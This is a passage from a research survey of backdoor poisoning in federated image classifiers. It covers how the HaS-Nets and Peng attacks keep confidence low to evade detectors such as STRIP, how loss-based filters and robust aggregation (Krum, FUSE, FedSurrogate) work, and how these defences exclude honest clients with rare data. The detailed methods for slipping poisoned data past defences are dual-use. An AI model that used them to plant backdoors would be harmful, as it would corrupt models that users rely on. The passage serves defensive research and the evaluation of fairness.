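An attacker who expects a defender to look for high confidence can avoid producing it. Ali, Nepal and colleagues (2020), in *HaS-Nets*, do this by spreading each poisoned example's label over several classes. If there are N classes and the attacker wants confidence ε, the chosen class gets ε and each of the others gets

$$\frac{1-\epsilon}{N-1}$$

With ten classes and ε = 0.4, the label assigns a probability of 0.4 to the attacker's class and about 0.067 to each of the others. Cross-entropy is smallest when the model's probabilities match the label, so training pushes the model's confidence towards 0.4. This is low, but still six times the probability of any other class, so the model predicts the attacker's class.

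Ali and colleagues' attack succeeded 99 per cent of the time against STRIP, a defence that perturbs an input in several ways and flags it if the predictions hardly vary. The success rate was 80 per cent against a detector that tests whole models with specially designed inputs, and 63.7 per cent against a defence that clips and perturbs gradients during training.

Many datasets accept only one label per example. Peng and colleagues get round this by changing the labels of only some images that carry the trigger. Let α be the probability that a clean model gives the attacker's class on an image, and p the chance that the attacker changes its label. The expected probability of the attacker's class after poisoning is

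$$\beta = \alpha + (1-\alpha)p$$

To reach β = 0.6, an image that looks nothing like the attacker's class (α = 0) needs p = 0.6, while one already on the boundary (α = 0.5) needs only p = 0.2. Low confidence before the attack thus reduces the number of wrong labels the attacker needs.

Peng and colleagues planted four such triggers at once, each in 1 per cent of the training images. When a test image contained one trigger, the model typically gave the attacker's class a probability of about 50 per cent, compared with nearly 100 per cent for an ordinary backdoor. On MNIST, STRIP caught every image with an ordinary patch trigger but missed 99.6 per cent of those from the new attack.

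The attack succeeded more than 94 per cent of the time on every dataset, but Peng and colleagues measured this with all four triggers present. If α = 0 and p = 0.6, the expected probability with all four is 1 − 0.4⁴, or 0.974, so most of the moderation in confidence is lost. They report that the attack usually needed at least two triggers to work acceptably.

An edge-case attacker could apply the same idea without a trigger by labelling 60 per cent of the 784 Southwest plane training images "truck" and the rest "plane", which gives about 470 wrong labels and 314 right ones. In the simplified calculation, the model would give "truck" a probability of 0.6. The attack would also be more fragile, because 156 correctly labelled images from honest clients would bring the two classes level, compared with 784 if the attacker had labelled every plane "truck". Keeping confidence moderate is therefore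 easiest where honest clients have almost no images of this kind.

### Filters that use the loss

Some defences filter training examples by their loss, which depends on the probability the model gives to the example's label, not on its top prediction. Suppose a model that has not trained on the poison gives a photograph of a Southwest plane a 0.98 probability of being a plane and 0.01 of being a truck. The loss is 0.02 if the photograph is labelled "plane" and 4.6 if it is labelled "truck". A filter that drops high-loss examples would therefore remove the poisoned photographs labelled "truck" and keep correctly labelled photographs of the same planes.

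Filtering by loss works much less well near a decision boundary. If a model gives an unusual seven a probability of 0.45 for "7" and 0.40 for "1", the loss is 0.80 with the correct label and 0.92 with the attacker's. A threshold that removes the image with one label will probably remove it with the other. Loss is therefore least useful on inputs with thin margins, which also take the least effort to attack.

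High-loss filters also remove clean examples that the model has yet to learn. If the model gives the correct label of a rare photograph a probability of only 0.05, the loss is 3.0, and the filter can't distinguish the photograph from a mislabelled one with the same loss. Many of the memorised ImageNet examples that Feldman and Zhang found are probably of this kind. Filtering late in training doesn't solve the problem, because by then the model may have memorised both the rare clean examples and the poisoned ones, leaving all of them with a low loss.

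Ali and colleagues propose a filter that uses a small set of clean examples, equal to 2 to 15 per cent of the training data. In every round, the defender trains the model briefly on this set and compares the loss on each other example before and after. The defender keeps the examples that benefit from the clean training for the next round and drops the rest. The filter reduced the success rate of several trigger attacks on images, text and sound from over 90 per cent to under 15 per cent.

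How well the method works depends on how closely the clean set resembles the rare input. It might work on Southwest planes even if the clean set contained none of them. Training on ordinary planes would probably raise the model's score for "plane" on Southwest photographs too, which would increase the loss on those labelled "truck". The method would help less with a correctly labelled example that shares few features with anything in the clean set, because the clean training would hardly change that example's loss and the filter might discard it.

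A filter could instead remove examples whose loss falls unusually fast. This suits attacks that use a fixed trigger, because every poisoned image contains the same pattern, so training on one strengthens the model's response to all the others. Ali and colleagues observed that the features of triggered images moved further from those of clean images with each training epoch.

A filter that flags examples whose loss falls quickly is less effective against poison without a trigger. Photographs of Southwest planes share some colours but vary in other ways, and their resemblance to ordinary planes makes the wrong label harder to learn. Their loss may fall about as fast as that of honest rare examples, and the attacker can slow it further by mixing correct and incorrect labels. In federated learning, the server would also have to rely on each client, including the attacker, to run the filter on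 its own data.

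## Whether defences also shut out honest users with unusual data

A client with correctly labelled photographs of Southwest planes sends the server an unusual update, and so does an attacker who labels the same photographs "truck". If the two updates lie equally far from the other updates, a filter based on distance must accept both or reject both. Accepting both lets the attack in, while rejecting both removes the correct labels that would have counteracted it. Wang and colleagues argue that the defences they tested force this choice on the server, which disadvantages people with uncommon data.

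Defenders answer that the honest and malicious updates differ in ways that distance does not measure. On a photograph of a Southwest plane, the honest update raises the score for "plane" and the malicious one raises the score for "truck", so a defender with a few such photographs on the server could tell them apart. *Fairis* (2026) uses similar reasoning to defend against attacks that make a model treat groups unequally. These attacks can keep the model's accuracy near normal, so the defence weights contributions by a fairness score instead of by distance. To test for an edge-case attack in this way, the defender would first have to guess which rare input to use.

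Wrongly rejecting a client can harm the client as well as lower the model's accuracy. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) lists damaged reputations, exclusion from later tasks and lost payments, and urges developers to weigh these harms against the risk of missing an attacker. Some designers openly accept less equal participation in exchange for security. Islam et al. (2025), in *FairEquityFL*, for example, temporarily suspend suspicious clients in a network of vehicles.

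### Honest clients with the attacker's images

Wang and colleagues divided their Southwest photographs between the attacker and ten honest clients, then counted how often the server accepted each client's updates. Krum, which applies one update per round, never chose a client with Southwest images. Multi-Krum occasionally accepted one, but only in rounds where several honest clients with such images took part.

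Both rules score an update by its distance to its nearest neighbours, so clients with similar unusual data improve each other's scores. This seldom helps a small group, because its members are rarely picked for the same round. If the server picks ten of 200 clients at random each round, only about 8 per cent of rounds include two or more of the ten Southwest clients.

Chance is unlikely to explain Krum's record over a long run, since it would have chosen one of these clients about five times in every 100 rounds if it had treated all clients equally. The amount of data may also have contributed. If the 784 training images were split evenly, each Southwest client would have about 71 more images than the average of 250, and Wang and colleagues found that clients with more data send longer updates. Giving ten other clients the same number of extra ordinary images would have separated the effect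 of having more data from the effect of having unusual data.

### The accuracy-parity ratio and the WOW Airlines test

To measure how unequally a model serves its users, Wang and colleagues divide the lowest accuracy on any client's data by the highest:

$$\text{AP ratio} = \frac{p_{\min}}{p_{\max}}$$

The ratio is 1 if the model is equally accurate for everyone and 0 if it gets every one of some client's examples wrong.

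"Attack of the Tails" split CIFAR-10 at random among 90 clients, all of whom took part in every round. One honest client also had 588 photographs of WOW Airlines planes, correctly labelled "airplane". An attacker trained on mislabelled Southwest planes for 50 consecutive rounds. With the Krum defence, the server kept the backdoor out but also rejected the WOW client's updates. The model then did poorly on WOW planes, which lowered the ratio of the lowest client accuracy to the highest. Without a defence the ratio was higher, but the backdoor got in.

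Average accuracy would barely reflect this, as a rough calculation shows. Each client had about 556 ordinary images. Suppose the model correctly classifies 80 per cent of each client's ordinary images but none of the WOW planes. Its accuracy for the WOW client is then 39 per cent, which gives a ratio of 0.49, but the average over all 90 clients falls only from 80 to 79.5 per cent.

The ratio depends on just two clients, and a model that is equally inaccurate for every client still scores 1. It also depends on how many rare images the client holds. If the client had 50 WOW photographs instead of 588, misclassifying all of them would give a ratio of 0.92. Accuracy on the WOW planes alone is easier to interpret.

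The test was also unusually hard on the honest client. Krum applies only one client's update per round, so over 50 rounds at least 40 of the 90 clients contribute nothing. Even a server that picked updates at random would have a 57 per cent chance of never picking the WOW client. Leaving out most clients does little harm because others hold similar images, but no other client had WOW planes. The WOW client also had about twice as much data as the others, which probably made its updates larger. The test is therefore good evidence that Krum can lose rare knowledge, but weaker evidence that it does so because the data are unusual.

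### Who loses accuracy

Robust rules can reduce accuracy for some participants even when nobody attacks. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) compared eight rules on medical data divided among real hospitals or regions. The table gives results for skin-lesion images from six honest centres. Accuracy is in per cent and gives each type of lesion equal weight. An influence of 1 means a centre had an equal share in the combined update.

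| Rule | Average accuracy | Accuracy at the worst-served centre | Least influential centre (influence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 49.6 | 43.8 | – |
| Median of each weight | 44.3 | 37.1 | Centre 0 (0.48) |
| Geometric median | 44.2 | 37.8 | Centre 0 (0.43) |
| Krum | 23.2 | 17.7 | Centre 0 (0.00) |
| Multi-Krum | 48.0 | 36.8 | Centre 3 (0.00) |
| Centred clipping | 49.4 | 43.5 | Centre 0 (0.83) |

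Multi-Krum lowered average accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, but it lowered accuracy at the worst-served centre by 7 points. It gave no influence to a centre with 1,807 training images. Centred clipping, which shortens updates that lie far from a reference point instead of discarding them, barely lowered accuracy.

The median rules sometimes gave a large centre the least influence. Centre 0 held 53.4 per cent of the images, but the rules discounted it because its updates were the most distant. The smallest centre benefited, with its accuracy rising from 76.6 to 91.3 per cent under the geometric median. On heart-disease data, the rules discounted a Swiss hospital with 30 training patients. Taking the median of each weight still raised accuracy at the worst-served hospital from 66.6 to 69.8 per cent, so less influence doesn't always mean lower accuracy.

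Complete exclusion can do much more harm. In Malkani's tests, leaving a hospital out of training lowered accuracy on its own patients by up to 34.4 points for heart disease and 42.0 for skin lesions. The tests used simple linear models and no backdoor attacks, so the size of these losses may not carry over to edge-case attacks.

Adding noise can affect users unequally even though it excludes none of them. It reduced accuracy more on Southwest planes than on ordinary ones, and the private training that Feldman described failed mostly on atypical examples even without an attacker.

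*Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a minority class, measured by the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most members of a class and raises few false alarms. Under attack, adding privacy noise to a robust rule reduced overall accuracy by 15 per cent, from 0.767 to 0.651, and the F1 score by 70 per cent, from 0.393 to 0.119. But the robust rule without noise had raised the F1 score from 0.030 to 0.393, so the noise removed most of the benefit that robust training gave the minority class.

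### Defences that try to avoid the trade-off

*Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) scores how isolated a client is compared with its neighbours. Lowering the detection threshold catches more attackers but also flags more honest clients, so the method repeats the detection over several rounds to make it more reliable. Its proof that honest clients score close to 1 applies only to those in a dense group, so it would not cover a lone client with rare data.

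Judging clients over several rounds helps an honest client that looks odd once by accident, but not one whose data are always unusual. Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, track how each client's updates drift over repeated appearances and treat enough drift in one direction as grounds for rejection. The updates of an honest client whose planes all come from one airline might also drift steadily, because its data are unusual in every round.

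*FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) is designed to reduce false alarms. It compares clients only on the layers where their updates differ most in direction. In the main tests, with 16 honest and four malicious clients, it wrongly flagged between 1.1 and 9.1 per cent of the honest ones. FLAME flagged about 32 per cent and another defence, Snowball, about 88 per cent, or roughly five and 14 of the 16 honest clients. Those two rates barely changed across four datasets, so both methods may have been discarding a nearly fixed number of clients, however unusual their data were.

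FedSurrogate also keeps part of every update it flags. It swaps the layers with the most disagreement for those of a similar trusted client, and gives the result a weight of 0.3 instead of 1. An honest client flagged by mistake still contributes, but loses anything the replaced layers had learned from its rare images. Abacha and colleagues tested only patch triggers and did not measure accuracy on rare data.

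Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, study a setting in which honest clients send large updates on purpose. In q-fair learning, a client whose data the model handles badly gets more influence, because it multiplies its update Δᵢ by a power of its loss Fᵢ:

$$u_i = F_i^{\,q}\,\Delta_i$$

A filter based on length then rejects updates from many of the clients the scheme is meant to help. Across four datasets, one such filter rejected 22 to 36 per cent of updates from the highest-loss fifth of honest clients, and 61 to 69 per cent of malicious updates.

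FUSE uses 20 labelled examples of each class, held by the server, to work out what an update from each class alone would look like. It then approximates every client's update by adding positive amounts of these class updates. It first rejects updates that need implausibly large amounts, then those that fit worst. This removed 86 to 99.8 per cent of malicious updates and at most 9.7 per cent of those from high-loss honest clients. Among these defences, FUSE provides the best evidence that a better measure than length can protect both security and honest users.

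The method's guarantees assume that honest clients differ only in how much of each class they have. If the server's 20 planes include none like Southwest's, a client with Southwest planes violates this assumption, and part of its update may fit none of the class updates. Part of an attacker's update may also fit none of them. A high loss does not necessarily mean the data is rare. The attacks in these experiments tried to damage the whole model, so they had no rare target that an honest client could have shared.

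Other claims to combine fairness and robustness rest on less relevant tests. *FedTilt* (2025) reports both in a toy example with two clients, where a negative setting reduces the influence of outliers, but that setting could also reduce the influence of rare, correctly labelled examples. Gai and colleagues tested CLIP-Fed on a version of CIFAR-10 whose classes shrink exponentially in size. Under a patch attack, average accuracy was 73.1 per cent with the defence and 70.9 per cent without it, but they give no figures for the smallest classes. Even those figures would not show how the defence affects rare members of a common class, such as Southwest planes.

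FedSurrogate, FUSE and CLIP-Fed therefore do not test the case that matters most here, an attack on a rare natural input when honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of it. Wang and colleagues included such clients in the Southwest experiment, but for Krum and Multi-Krum they reported how often the server accepted those clients' updates, not how accurately the model classified their images of Southwest planes.

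### What a fair evaluation would report

Average accuracy is a weak measure of whether a defence excludes honest users. *SABRE-FL* (2025) treats stable averages as reassuring after its filter mistakenly removes one or two honest clients. On five datasets, removing the second client changed average accuracy by between +0.1 and −2.3 percentage points. In the WOW calculation, average accuracy changes by half a percentage point when the model gets all of a client's rare images wrong.

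A low attack success rate is not enough either. If a defended model calls every Southwest plane a bird, the attack has failed to produce the label "truck", but the model still misclassifies all of those planes. Researchers should therefore report accuracy on held-out, correctly labelled examples of the target and of a second rare input that nobody attacks, such as the WOW planes, because a filter may harm people who have nothing to do with the attack.

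Researchers also need to report acceptance rates separately for attackers, ordinary honest clients and honest clients with rare data. A 5 per cent false-alarm rate could mean that every honest client is rejected in one round out of 20, or that one honest client in 20 is rejected in every round. Researchers could also vary the number of honest clients that have the target input, starting from one, since Multi-Krum's behaviour suggests that a client's chance of acceptance depends on whether similar clients take part in the same round.

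FUSE also rejected honest clients when there were no attackers. Sun, Liu and colleagues set it to expect four malicious updates on MNIST but sent none. Accuracy stayed stable, but the server kept 61 per cent of honest clients' fairness-weighted influence, compared with 84 per cent when there were four attackers.

Malkani's leave-out runs offer a way to separate the harm from an attack from the loss of honest data:

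$$\text{attacked} - \text{clean} = (\text{absent} - \text{clean}) + (\text{attacked} - \text{absent})$$

When the largest skin-lesion centre attacked a server that used the median of each weight, the model's accuracy fell by 11.3 points. Of these, 7.5 points came from losing the centre's honest data, which would also be lost if the centre took no part.

Researchers could test for exclusion directly by training a defended model twice without an attacker, once with the honest client that holds the rare planes and once without it. If including the client raises an undefended model's accuracy on those planes but leaves the defended model's unchanged, the defence has in effect shut the client out, even if the server accepted some of its updates.
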